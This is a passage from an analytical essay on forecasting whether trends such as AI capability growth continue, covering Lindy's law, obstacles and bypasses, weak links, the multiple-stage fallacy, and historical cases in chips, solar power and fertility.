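The derivation takes only a few lines. Suppose a trend is p years old and will last T years in total. If someone observes it at a random moment, the fraction p/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend has at least n more years left when T is at least p + n, which is the same as p/T being no more than p/(p + n). The chance that a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 is that small is simply p/(p + n), so

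chance of lasting at least n more years = p / (p + n)

The chance that a seven-year trend ends within two years is therefore 1 − 7/9, which is Alexander's 22%. The chance that it lasts at least seven more years is 7/14, so the median remaining time is seven years. Gott's preferred 95% range for the remaining time runs from 1/39 of the trend's present age to 39 times it, or about nine weeks to 273 years for the AI trend.

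Under this rule, the mean total length of the trend is infinite. The total length has a 1/2 chance of being between 7 and 14 years, a 1/4 chance of being between 14 and 28, a 1/8 chance of being between 28 and 56, and so on. Each range is half as likely as the one before but covers lengths twice as long, so each adds the same amount to the mean, and there are infinitely many ranges. The mean is useless in practice because it depends entirely on absurdly long lifetimes.

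Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, points out that people often confuse two versions of the law, one in which the median remaining life equals the present age and one in which the mean does. They can't both be true. Alexander states the law in terms of average remaining life but calculates with the median. If the mean remaining life of AI's trend is seven years, the median is only 2.9 years, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 40%, rather than the 22% given by the median version.

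Ord also uses a method from Pierre-Simon Laplace to reach nearly the same law without assuming a random moment of observation. Suppose the trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is, and every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the outset. After seven years without an end, the chance of an end in the next year is 1/9, and the chance of one within two years is 20%. Surviving for seven years doesn't make the trend less likely to end, but it is evidence that the yearly chance of ending was never very high.

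In this version, the rule weakens if the risk of ending rises with the trend's age. If the risk rises in proportion to age, the chance of an end within two years is again roughly 40%. If it rises exponentially, as it does for ageing humans, the Lindy effect disappears. AI progress may be closer to that case than a book in print is, because it has depended on exponentially growing spending, and each further doubling is harder to pay for.

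The 22% figure also depends on the start date. Counting from 2024 would raise it to 50%, and counting from 2017, the year Alexander gives for GPT-1, would lower it to 18%. Alexander calls the usual choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary.

The moment of observation may not be random. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, says he wouldn't use his formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests are there to see it begin. The timing isn't random for AI trends either, because people ask about them more as the technology becomes more impressive. Suppose the number of people asking doubles every year until the trend ends. Then three quarters of them ask during its last two years, and a randomly chosen asker should expect the end much sooner than Gott's formula implies. Interest in AI probably doesn't follow that pattern exactly, but the example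 shows how much the 22% depends on assuming that the moment is random.

Gott defends the method with its track record. Of the 44 plays running on and around Broadway on the day his paper came out, 40 had closed by 2007, all within his 95% ranges. His ranges were also right for about 95% of 313 world leaders. These are easy tests, though, because the top of each range is 1,521 times the bottom. They provide little support for the median, which Alexander relies on.

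Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, used dogs to test Gott's rule that something has an even chance of lasting to twice its present age. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its age, and he gave Gott two-to-one odds. By his own rule, Gott should have expected to gain $3,000 from the six bets. He refused them, and Caves would have won all six.

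Gott replied that his formula applies to a dog picked at random from the whole list, and that the oldest dogs are special. Caves thinks this reply amounts to conceding the point. About half of any random group of dogs are in the first half of their lives, but to predict whether a particular dog of known age is, a forecaster needs to know how long dogs usually live. Caves concludes that the rule is the best available only when nobody can identify a relevant time scale, but AI forecasters always know how old they think the trend is.

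They also know some relevant time scales. For example, OpenAI projects that growth in computing spending will slow from about 2028, and reinforcement learning has limited room left to scale up. Neither fact shows when progress will slow, but both are better evidence than the trend's age. Alexander would accept this, since he recommends Lindy's law only for people who have no explicit model. For those people, his 22% is a reasonable starting point, though the other versions of the rule suggest that anything from 20% to 40% is about as defensible.

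Gregory Lewis, who complained that AI measures lack a fixed unit, would instead start by assuming that trends tend to level off earlier rather than later. He holds this view only weakly and says there have been many exceptions and big misses. His reason is that exponential growth reaches physical limits surprisingly fast. For example, a population of 1,000 growing by 0.9% a year would equal the number of atoms in the observable universe after about 20,000 years.

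Time horizons would get very large much sooner than that. If a 16-hour horizon kept doubling every seven months for another seven years, the median under Lindy's law, it would reach about 33 working years. At the more recent pace of tenfold a year, it would reach 80,000 working years. Lewis thinks that knowing the mechanism behind a trend usually provides much better evidence than a general assumption like this, but he isn't sure anyone understands AI progress well enough to have that evidence.

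## When does an unsolved problem stop a trend?

Anyone who understands the mechanism behind a trend should also have some idea of what could stop it. Sceptics of AI progress have pointed to shortages of training text and electricity, the lack of continual learning, and possible government intervention. Forecasters need different evidence to judge each kind of obstacle.

### Four kinds of obstacle

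A hard limit is a bound that physics, logic or arithmetic sets and that someone can calculate in advance. Light takes about 37 milliseconds to get from New York to London and back, so no data link between the two cities can have a shorter round trip. If a company's link takes 150 milliseconds and the delay halves every two years, the trend has to end within about four years, however much anyone spends. To establish a hard limit, a forecaster needs the calculation, the current level, and good reason to think the calculation's assumptions fit the technology. Even then, the limit applies only to the quantity in the calculation. The company could keep copies of its data in London and answer customers there in a few milliseconds, although signals would cross the Atlantic no faster.

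Scarce inputs are harder to judge, because supply responds to price. The forecaster has to estimate how much of the input producers could supply, how fast use is growing, and what buyers would do if it became expensive. The size of the supply affects the date of a shortage less than most people expect. If supply can grow to 100 times what developers use today, and their use triples every year, they run short after a little over four years. If supply could actually grow to 1,000 times current use, a sceptic who assumed 100 would predict the shortage only about two years too early. The predicted date is much less reliable if developers learn to make the same progress with less of the input, which is a common response to high prices.

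Dwarkesh Patel's argument about continual learning concerns a missing method, something that further progress supposedly requires but nobody knows how to do. The main evidence for this kind of obstacle is failed attempts, which count for more if many capable people have tried for a long time and their partial solutions have stopped improving. The forecaster also needs evidence that the trend depends on the method. AI systems have lacked continual learning throughout METR's record, and their time horizons have grown anyway. Anyone who expects this gap to stop that growth has to explain why it will start to matter now. But Patel's claim is about humanlike labour, which time horizons measure poorly, so the record doesn't refute it.

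Lindy's law applies to unsolved problems as well as to trends. It gives a problem that has gone unsolved for 20 years only a 20% chance of being solved in the next five. But research effort may be a better measure than years. If the effort spent on the problem doubles every two years, researchers will do about as much work in the next two years as in all the years before, so the law, applied to effort instead of years, gives a 50% chance of a solution within two years.

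Lack of money or will is the easiest obstacle to observe and the least permanent. Budgets, contracts and laws are often public, and a company's projections can show a slowdown coming, as OpenAI's spending plans do for 2028. But investors and governments can change their minds within months, and a ban or funding cut stops a trend only if it applies to everyone who could continue it.

People often mistake a missing method or a lack of investment for a hard limit. Unless someone can prove that language models can't reason, the claim that they can't means only that nobody has found a method for it. Similarly, "there isn't enough electricity" may mean that nobody has paid for the power stations yet.

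### The argument for bypass

A real obstacle can stay unsolved without stopping the trend. Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a sequence that she thinks happens often. Some people point to a rising curve and predict that it will continue. Others reply that whatever is driving it has built-in limits, and in a sense they are right, because that driver does run out. Then something unexpected takes over and the quantity that people cared about keeps rising, so the first group's forecast comes true even though their explanation was wrong.

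Vaintrob argues that the drivers people can name produce only part of the growth. These drivers often result from some broader force, such as a strong incentive to improve a product. If one driver fails, the incentive remains, and people look for another. Forecasters struggle to anticipate the alternatives, partly because nobody has discovered some of them yet. A forecast that adds up the known drivers therefore tends to be too low. Vaintrob concludes only that simply extending the curve deserves some weight alongside more detailed reasoning.

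Eric Drexler argues similarly in *The Bypass Principle* that existing obstacles are "concrete and obvious in a way that alternatives are not." He describes three ways around them. People can split a job into parts and automate only some of them. They can replace a whole process, for example by having AI systems consult all of a program's users at once instead of having developers hold one long meeting after another. Or new companies can replace old ones that refuse to change. Drexler thinks this will be easiest in supply chains, because a manufacturer's customers care about what arrives and how much it costs, and have little reason to care how the factory works.

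Most of Drexler's examples were predictions when he wrote them. He also cites protein design, which was so difficult that it long held back efforts to build atomically precise devices, until AI provided better methods. But that looks more like solving the problem than going around it. If every success counts as a bypass and every failure as a bypass that hasn't happened yet, no evidence could count against the principle. To make it testable, a forecaster would have to say how soon progress will resume.

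One critic of Vaintrob's argument also noted that a new S-curve may not start when the last one levels off. The critic cited the "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed, and said they had lasted for decades. Another participant replied that the usual dates are 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, and that a graph of computer chess performance shows no obvious sign of either. So some AI abilities may have kept improving while enthusiasm and funding stalled.

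Even fairly short gaps between one driver of a trend and the next can cause large forecasting errors. Suppose each driver doubles a quantity every year for five years, and each replacement then takes two years to arrive. In 14 years the quantity doubles ten times, growing about a thousandfold, and anyone who predicted that each obstacle would be bypassed would seem to have been right. But the original trend line predicted 14 doublings, which would have made the quantity 16 times larger.

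Sometimes nothing replaces a trend's old driver when it runs out. The growth rate of the world's population peaked about 60 years ago, and since then the population has grown by roughly the same number of people each year. Growth had sped up mainly because death rates fell while birth rates stayed high. Once birth rates fell too, nothing else kept the growth rate up. AI developers have more ways to keep a trend going. The gap between drivers is likely to be short if a replacement already partly works when the old driver runs out and many separate teams would profit from improving it. If the replacement requires an idea that nobody has had, there is little basis for predicting when it will arrive.

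### Substitutes and weak links

Whether one failure matters depends on how the parts are connected. Three bridges side by side across a river are substitutes, so if one closes, drivers can use the other two. But if a single road crosses three rivers in a row, one closed bridge blocks the whole road. Side-by-side bridges can together carry the sum of their capacities, while a road with bridges in a row can carry only as much traffic as its narrowest bridge.

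People who expect a trend to get around an unsolved problem assume that other parts of the technology can make up for the missing one, while people who expect a bottleneck assume that every part is needed. Both can be right about different levels of the same technology. A developer can raise a model's test scores with more computing power, better data or a better training method, and these can partly replace one another. But a company that wants to sell a new drug needs a molecule, a trial, a factory and a licence, and a better molecule doesn't make up for a missing licence. So AI abilities could stay on trend while their effects on the economy fall far behind.

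Computer designers have a formula for the case where a job needs every part. It is called Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes nine hours of a ten-hour job 100 times faster, those nine hours shrink to about five and a half minutes. The tenth hour still takes an hour, so the whole job is only about nine times faster. Making the AI infinitely fast would save only about five more minutes.

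| Share of the job made faster | Speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Drexler uses nearly the same arithmetic to argue for the other side. He points out that automating 90% of a production system could make each worker ten times as productive, and thinks that focusing on the remaining 10% distracts people from how disruptive this would be. Both readings of the table are correct, because the tenth hour limits the speed-up to a factor of ten, which is still a large gain.

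The law also assumes that the tasks in the job stay the same. If the remaining hour is a meeting and the company halves it, the overall speed-up rises from 9 times to 17 times. Once AI is very fast, nearly all further gains come from reducing the work it can't do, so companies have a growing incentive to redesign the job.

Economists call parts like the tenth hour weak links. In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the example is that computers can invert matrices at lightning speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero. For an economy with two kinds of task, a standard formula is

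output = (s × x^ρ + (1 − s) × y^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here x and y are the amounts done of each task, both starting at 1, and s is the first task's initial share of spending. Suppose AI increases x without limit while y stays at 1. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative and x^ρ approaches zero, so output approaches a ceiling of (1 − s)^(1/ρ). When σ is one half, this ceiling is 1/(1 − s), the same as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 1 or more, output has no ceiling.

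A Chinese-language review from ShanghaiTech University reports Jones's results from this kind of calculation. Software development is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. Automating all knowledge work, about a third of the economy, would produce a one-time gain of about 50%. Even spread over 20 years, that gain would add about two percentage points to growth each year.

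The result depends heavily on σ, though. For the same third of the economy, the two-task formula gives a ceiling of about 14% extra output if σ is 0.25, 50% if it is 0.5, and a fivefold increase if it is 0.8. Anyone who uses weak links to predict small effects therefore needs good evidence about how easily tasks substitute for one another, and has to assume that people won't reorganise the work to make substitution easier.

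Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, base their forecast on American history. They find that within a given task, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than the productivity of workers. At that rate, machines double their advantage about every 24 years, so the economy gains each time it shifts a task from workers to machines. Markus' Academy's summary of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes about half of past economic growth to automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that their model projects output only 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

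Jones accepts that AI abilities will keep growing very rapidly, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). But Jones and Tonetti disagree with AI optimists about which trend will determine economic growth. They fit their model to the historical pace of automation, while the optimists extend the recent growth in AI abilities.

They also disagree about which links will stay weak. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor agrees that some will still limit growth after 2030, but expects them to involve things like energy and very little human labour. On this view, the main obstacle for robots is fairly ordinary hardware engineering, and recent software already shows signs of making up for clumsy hardware. If so, the remaining obstacles are mostly scarce inputs, which companies can buy more of.

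Weak links delay benefits, but they don't protect against harm in the same way. Jones points out that if production needs every link, an attacker has to break only one. An AI system that is superhuman at software engineering and poor at everything else might add little to economic output, but someone could still use it to hack the financial system.

### Multiplying a list of obstacles

Sceptics often list everything that has to go right, estimate the chance of each step, and multiply. With ten steps, the result is usually small even when each step looks likely.

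| Chance of each step | Chance of all ten | Chance of all ten if each step also has a backup route |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 80% | 11% | 35% |
| 90% | 35% | 60% |

The second column assumes that the steps are independent. The third adds one unlisted backup for each step, with a 50% chance of working if the listed route fails. A step with a 60% chance then succeeds 80% of the time, and the chance of completing all ten rises from 0.6% to 11%. So a forecaster who overlooks one such backup at each step can underestimate the chance of success by a factor of nearly 18.

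Correlation between the steps can matter even more. Suppose AI is equally likely to be an easy problem, where each step has a 95% chance of success, or a hard one, where each has a 25% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, as in the table's first row. But the chance that all ten succeed is 30%, because nearly all the steps succeed if the problem is easy. Each success is evidence that the problem is easy, so the chance of the next step rises from 60% to 80% after one success, 90% after two and 94% after three. Multiplying these rising probabilities gives the correct 30%, about 50 times higher than the result of multiplying ten 60% chances together.

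Eliezer Yudkowsky named this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

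Yudkowsky describes three errors. When people imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded, they don't raise their estimates for the later ones enough. They treat a stage as necessary when there are other ways to get past it. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can push the total towards zero by adding stages. The last two stages of Trump's campaign must have had chances of something like 90% and 80% to match the market price, and Yudkowsky notes that those numbers would have sounded very overconfident beforehand.

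Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid mathematics. Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that calling it a fallacy lets people dismiss any estimate made in stages without finding an actual mistake. One cited a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. A critic of such an estimate should therefore be able to say which step has the wrong probability or isn't necessary.

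The best-known list of this kind for AI is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. They call artificial general intelligence (AGI) transformative if it can do nearly any human task at an affordable price. This excludes superhuman AI that is too expensive to use widely and cheap AI with uneven abilities. Each estimate below assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

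| What has to happen by 2043 | Estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems learn new tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Human-level work costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots become widespread | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression (five steps combined) | 38% | 0.4% |

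The average step has a chance of about 58%. To get the total above 10%, the average would have to be about 79%, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider unreasonably high.

They knew about the multiple-stage fallacy. When a reader objected that several steps were probably correlated, they agreed that the steps were "massively correlated" and said their conditional estimates already allowed for this. Without the earlier successes, for example, they would have put the chance of enough chips far below 46%. This method is correct, but it requires people to imagine a surprising world and fully revise their beliefs to fit it. Someone who gives the first three steps only a 4% chance should be astonished if they all happen, and might then reconsider whether chips and robots are so difficult. One of the pair acknowledged that faster AI self-improvement would make their conditional estimates look too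 low and too independent. METR's later evidence that AI had roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic makes that problem more serious.

Conditional probabilities also don't help if the steps can replace one another. A better algorithm needs less computation, so very good algorithms could make up for expensive chips. One critic compared the estimate to calculating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. The sum has a one in two chance of being above average, but the chance that all five are is only 1 in 32. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who did consider algorithms that use much less computation than the brain, but it is still right to ask about each row whether progress on another step could make up for failure on this one.

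Even if their 0.4% is right, it applies to a very demanding target. An AI system doesn't need cheap robots to automate AI research or break into a bank's computers, so the figure is weak evidence about the chance of either.

Long lists can mislead optimists too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing many ways for an event to happen, and giving each a modest chance, can make the event seem too likely. If ten routes around an obstacle are independent and each has a 10% chance of working, there is a 65% chance that at least one works. But if all ten depend on the same scarce chip, they may all fail together, and the true chance could be close to 10%.

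### Obstacles that nobody listed

People who make plans usually give obstacles too little weight, so Yudkowsky's warning is not a reason for forecasters to ignore lists of obstacles. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could, but they took more than 55.

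The table of ten steps helps explain why. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of finishing on time, and a delay in any step delays the whole project, the project has only a 35% chance of finishing on time. Somebody who looks at the steps one by one sees nothing to worry about. Plans also leave out unforeseen problems, such as an illness or a broken laptop.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people allow for such omissions, as they describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They used a fault tree, a chart that sorts possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. One group of students saw the full chart, which had six branches for specific causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Another group saw it without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief.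 Both groups estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch on their chart.

Students with the full chart put about 8 failures in 100 under "all other problems" and 39 under the three branches missing from the second group's chart. The second group should therefore have put about 47 under "other", but they put only twice as many there as the first group and gave too many failures to the branches they could see. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as bad at allowing for the missing branches. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened chart also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

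The experiment shows that people's estimates depend on what the chart includes, but it didn't check those estimates against repair records, so it doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. A fuller chart can also mislead. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that a problem seemed more important when they split it into two branches. The same effect may make "something derails AI progress" seem more likely when it appears as five separate steps.

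These results support Drexler's point that visible obstacles get too much attention, but they apply equally to visible ways around those obstacles. A sceptic who lists ten obstacles probably underestimates the solutions that aren't on the list, and an AI company with a detailed plan probably underestimates the obstacles the plan leaves out. Adding an "other" category helps only if the forecaster gives it much more weight than feels natural.

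Extrapolating a trend doesn't require a list of obstacles. METR's record since 2019 already reflects both unexpected setbacks and unexpected new methods, and extending the line assumes that both will keep occurring at about the same rate. That assumption is least safe when developers go far beyond their past experience, for instance if the next step needs 100 times as much electricity as any of them has used. In that case, the record contains no examples of the obstacles they are about to meet, so even an incomplete list of those obstacles is useful evidence.

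## Which trends continued past obstacles that experts had named?

Transistor counts have kept growing since the 1960s, even though chipmakers had to go beyond all past experience every few years and engineers could list what was likely to stop them each time. Experts also expected solar power to stop growing rapidly, birth rates to stop falling and metals to stop getting cheaper, and they were wrong for years or decades. These cases are useful for finding out what kind of mistake the experts made, but they can't show how often trends survive, because they are famous for the failed predictions. Two of the predictions look better in 2026 than they did a few years ago.

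### Transistor counts

In 1965 Gordon Moore drew a line through five data points and extended it by ten years. The number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, so he predicted it would grow from about 64 to 65,000 by 1975. His prediction was very nearly right, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*.

In 1975 Moore attributed the growth in the number of components per chip to bigger chips, smaller features, and cleverer packing of the parts. According to Semiconductor Digest, he expected the gains from packing to run out within four or five years, so he predicted that doubling would slow to once every two years. Roughly that pace then held for decades. By considering each driver separately, Moore made a better forecast than he would have by simply extrapolating the trend.

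Most later predictions of the end concerned the size of the features. Chipmakers print circuits by optical lithography, which means shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, called a resist. Experts thought that light waves were too long to print much finer patterns. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traces their predictions back to 1977 and a standard formula from optics:

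smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k₁ depends on the resist and the rest of the process. In 1977 experts took k₁ to be 1, the largest practical aperture to be 0.167 and the shortest practical wavelength to be about 240 nanometres. These values give a limit of 1.44 microns (thousandths of a millimetre).

The figure of 0.167 came partly from the mirrors in the machines of the time, which engineers couldn't easily make larger, and partly from a second formula. A larger lens prints finer lines but has a shallower depth of focus, the range of heights at which the image stays sharp:

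depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. With k₁ at 1, the wavelength cancels out and the largest allowable numerical aperture is 0.5/3, or 0.167. The 3 was only what factories needed at the time, although the limit looked like pure physics.

During the 1980s, Nikon and Canon built much larger glass lenses, chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the feature size, and better resists lowered k₁.

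| Assumptions | Wavelength | Aperture | k₁ | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 436 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 microns |
| Predicted limit | 240 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 microns |
| With larger lenses | 240 nm | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 microns |
| With the best resists and process control too | 240 nm | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 microns |

The formula was correct, but the experts had filled it in with values from current engineering practice and treated the result as a physical limit. Henderson reports that by 1994 they had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected to reach it within three or four years. They were wrong again. By then IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, the expected successor to optical lithography. SemiWiki calls that effort a dead end, based on the false assumption that light couldn't print features smaller than 0.25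 microns. SPIE's *FAB Expectations* repeats a joke among lithographers that the death of optical lithography is always seven years away.

Some later warnings were more careful. The American industry's roadmap marked the steps beyond 100 nanometres in red to show that nobody agreed on how to achieve them, as MIT Technology Review's *Chips Go Nano* explains. In 1999 an Intel scientist warned in *Science* that transistors would soon be made of fewer than 100 atoms each, too small to control, according to The Register's *Intel admits founder's Law on its last legs* (1999). Both warnings correctly identified missing methods. The industry's first plan for finer features, light with a wavelength of 157 nanometres, failed mainly for lack of suitable lens materials. Chipmakers instead kept their 193-nanometre light and put liquid between the lens and the wafer, as Optics & Photonics News' *A Roadmap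 for Optical Lithography* describes.

By then they were close to a hard limit. In a single exposure k₁ can't go below ¼, and in air the aperture can't exceed 1, so 193-nanometre light can't print lines narrower than about 48 nanometres. The liquid raises the maximum aperture. Chipmakers later got further by printing a layer in several passes, then by switching to extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The optical limit still held, but only for a single exposure with a given kind of light.

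Continuing the trend took far more research each decade. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of transistor counts divided by research effort, which it measures as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Growth stayed at about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 while effort rose 18-fold, so productivity fell by 6.8% a year. Even with the most conservative measure of spending, it fell by a factor of eight. At 2014 productivity, the research effort of 1971 would have increased transistor counts by only about 2% a year.

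Bloom and colleagues assumed steady growth, but any slowdown would strengthen their result. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* reports that progress has been slightly slower than predicted since about 2010, and that in 2022 the head of Nvidia considered the law dead while the head of Intel did not.

The 1.44-micron limit was never real, and engineers solved or bypassed the later obstacles, though doing so became more expensive. Buyers also wanted more than a higher transistor count. In the late 1990s an Intel executive told the trade association AFCEA to expect chips with a billion transistors running at 10 gigahertz by 2011. Chips reached that transistor count by then, but not that speed.

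### Solar power

In its 2010 annual long-range energy outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world would have 294 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels installed in 2030, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. The world had about 305 GW by the end of 2016, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions*. The 2015 outlook projected that new installations would average about 34 GW a year, while Breyer (2015), in *Why does the IEA keep underestimating solar and wind?*, expected at least 50 GW in 2015 alone. The 2018 outlook projected that yearly installations would decline to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world installed 634 GW in 2025.

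The IEA defends its solar projections by saying they aren't forecasts. Most critics use the outlook's main scenario, which until 2018 was the New Policies Scenario. Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that this scenario assumes governments keep their current policies and renew them when they expire. It therefore shows what would happen if governments did nothing more, rather than what will happen. But governments did do more. China, for example, raised its solar target for 2020 from 1.8 GW to 105 GW between 2008 and 2016. If the policy assumption is false, a large miss doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong.

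But Koomey argues that the scenario contradicts itself. Panels get cheaper as cumulative production grows, so installing 100 GW a year for two decades, on top of the roughly 400 GW that existed in 2017, would multiply total capacity by six and roughly halve the cost. Cheaper panels would presumably attract more buyers. And if policy alone had produced exponential growth so far, keeping the same policies shouldn't stop that growth immediately.

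The IEA also underestimated solar in its scenarios with stronger climate policies. In its 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, yearly solar installations peak at 657 GW in 2040. The world nearly reached that figure 15 years early, with much weaker climate policies than the scenario assumes. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University studied every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022, and wrote in pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate, unlike those for solar.

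Real forecasts were more accurate, but also too low. In 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF forecast 124 to 157 GW of solar installations for 2021. By 2021 it expected 160 to 209 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. In 2019 BloombergNEF was forecasting only two years ahead, which was easier than the IEA's task. The IEA's defence explains part of its error, but the agency also seems to have underestimated how much falling costs would increase demand.

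The IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, published after the agency's 2018 outlook, argued against extrapolating the trend. Installations had grown by 27% a year for five years, and it argued that continuing at this pace would far exceed what governments planned. A second obstacle was that solar panels all produce power at the same time of day, so each new panel makes midday electricity less valuable. It warned that without more government support, the market "may stagnate or decline".

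Its own calculation gives a fair test of the trend line, starting from 97 GW in 2017.

| Year | GW installed if 27% growth had continued | GW installed or expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 252 | 160–209 |
| 2025 | 656 | 634 |
| 2026 | 834 | 547 |
| 2030 | 2,169 | 632 |

The line was too high in 2021 and almost exactly right in 2025, but then the boom stopped. The figures for 2026 and 2030 are the IEA's latest forecasts, as reported in Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026), which also gives reasons for this year's 14% fall, the first in over a decade. China now makes solar producers sell on the open market, at much lower prices than they used to get, and several large markets have more midday power than they can use. BloombergNEF expects Chinese installations to drop from 383 GW to 243 GW. It didn't predict this either. As late as August it forecast 649 GW worldwide for 2026,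 and it cut this to 556 GW on 30 November, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026).

The IEA had therefore identified real obstacles, but they took hold eight years later than its scenario implied, after yearly solar installations had grown more than sixfold. Until then, cheaper panels and stronger policies more than offset them. At least until 2025, planning a power grid around the 2018 outlook would have been a much worse mistake than extending the past trend. Both the IEA and BloombergNEF expect growth to resume in 2027, but so slowly that extending the past trend would overestimate installations in 2030 by a factor of more than three.

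Annual installations are also an imperfect measure of what people care about. Panels keep working for decades, so total capacity grows even in a year when installations fall. The IEA expected solar output to rise by around 600 terawatt-hours in 2026, about as much as in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (2026). But a panel that its owner has to switch off at noon still counts fully towards capacity, even though it does nothing for the climate while it is off.

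### Birth rates

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through today's birth rates at every age. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself in the long run without immigration. When a country's rate fell well below that, the United Nations usually projected that it would level off and recover.

Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024) compares successive UN projections since 2010 with the actual rates.

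| Country | Rate in 2010 | Rate in 2019 | What the UN kept projecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1.86 | 1.36 | A recovery |
| South Korea | 1.22 | 0.91 | A recovery |
| United States | 1.93 | 1.69 | A recovery |
| China | 1.69 | 1.50 | A slow recovery |
| India | 2.60 | 2.11 | A slower decline |

The post started by choosing the six countries where fertility rates had fallen most, although it calls its method unbiased. Forecasts for those countries would look too high even if the UN's errors were random, just as analysts' forecasts for the stocks that fell most last year will mostly have been too high. China, India and the United States are better evidence, because the post included them for their population size. A reader pointed out that in most of the countries where the majority of future births will occur, fertility had fallen less than the UN expected, so those forecasts were too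 low.

For low-fertility countries, though, the UN's projections were consistently wrong in the same way. An engineer who predicted the end of optical lithography could cite the wavelength of light as a limit, but the UN assumed that fertility would return to a more normal level without identifying anything that would make people have more children. When the rate fell again, the next projection started from the new low and turned upwards again. The UN's 2024 projections still have Italy's fertility rate rising, from 1.21 to 1.33 and later 1.40, according to OECD's *Fertility*.

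A straight-line extrapolation would also have failed eventually. South Korea's fertility rate fell by about 0.034 a year between 2010 and 2019, and a line at that slope reaches zero around 2045.

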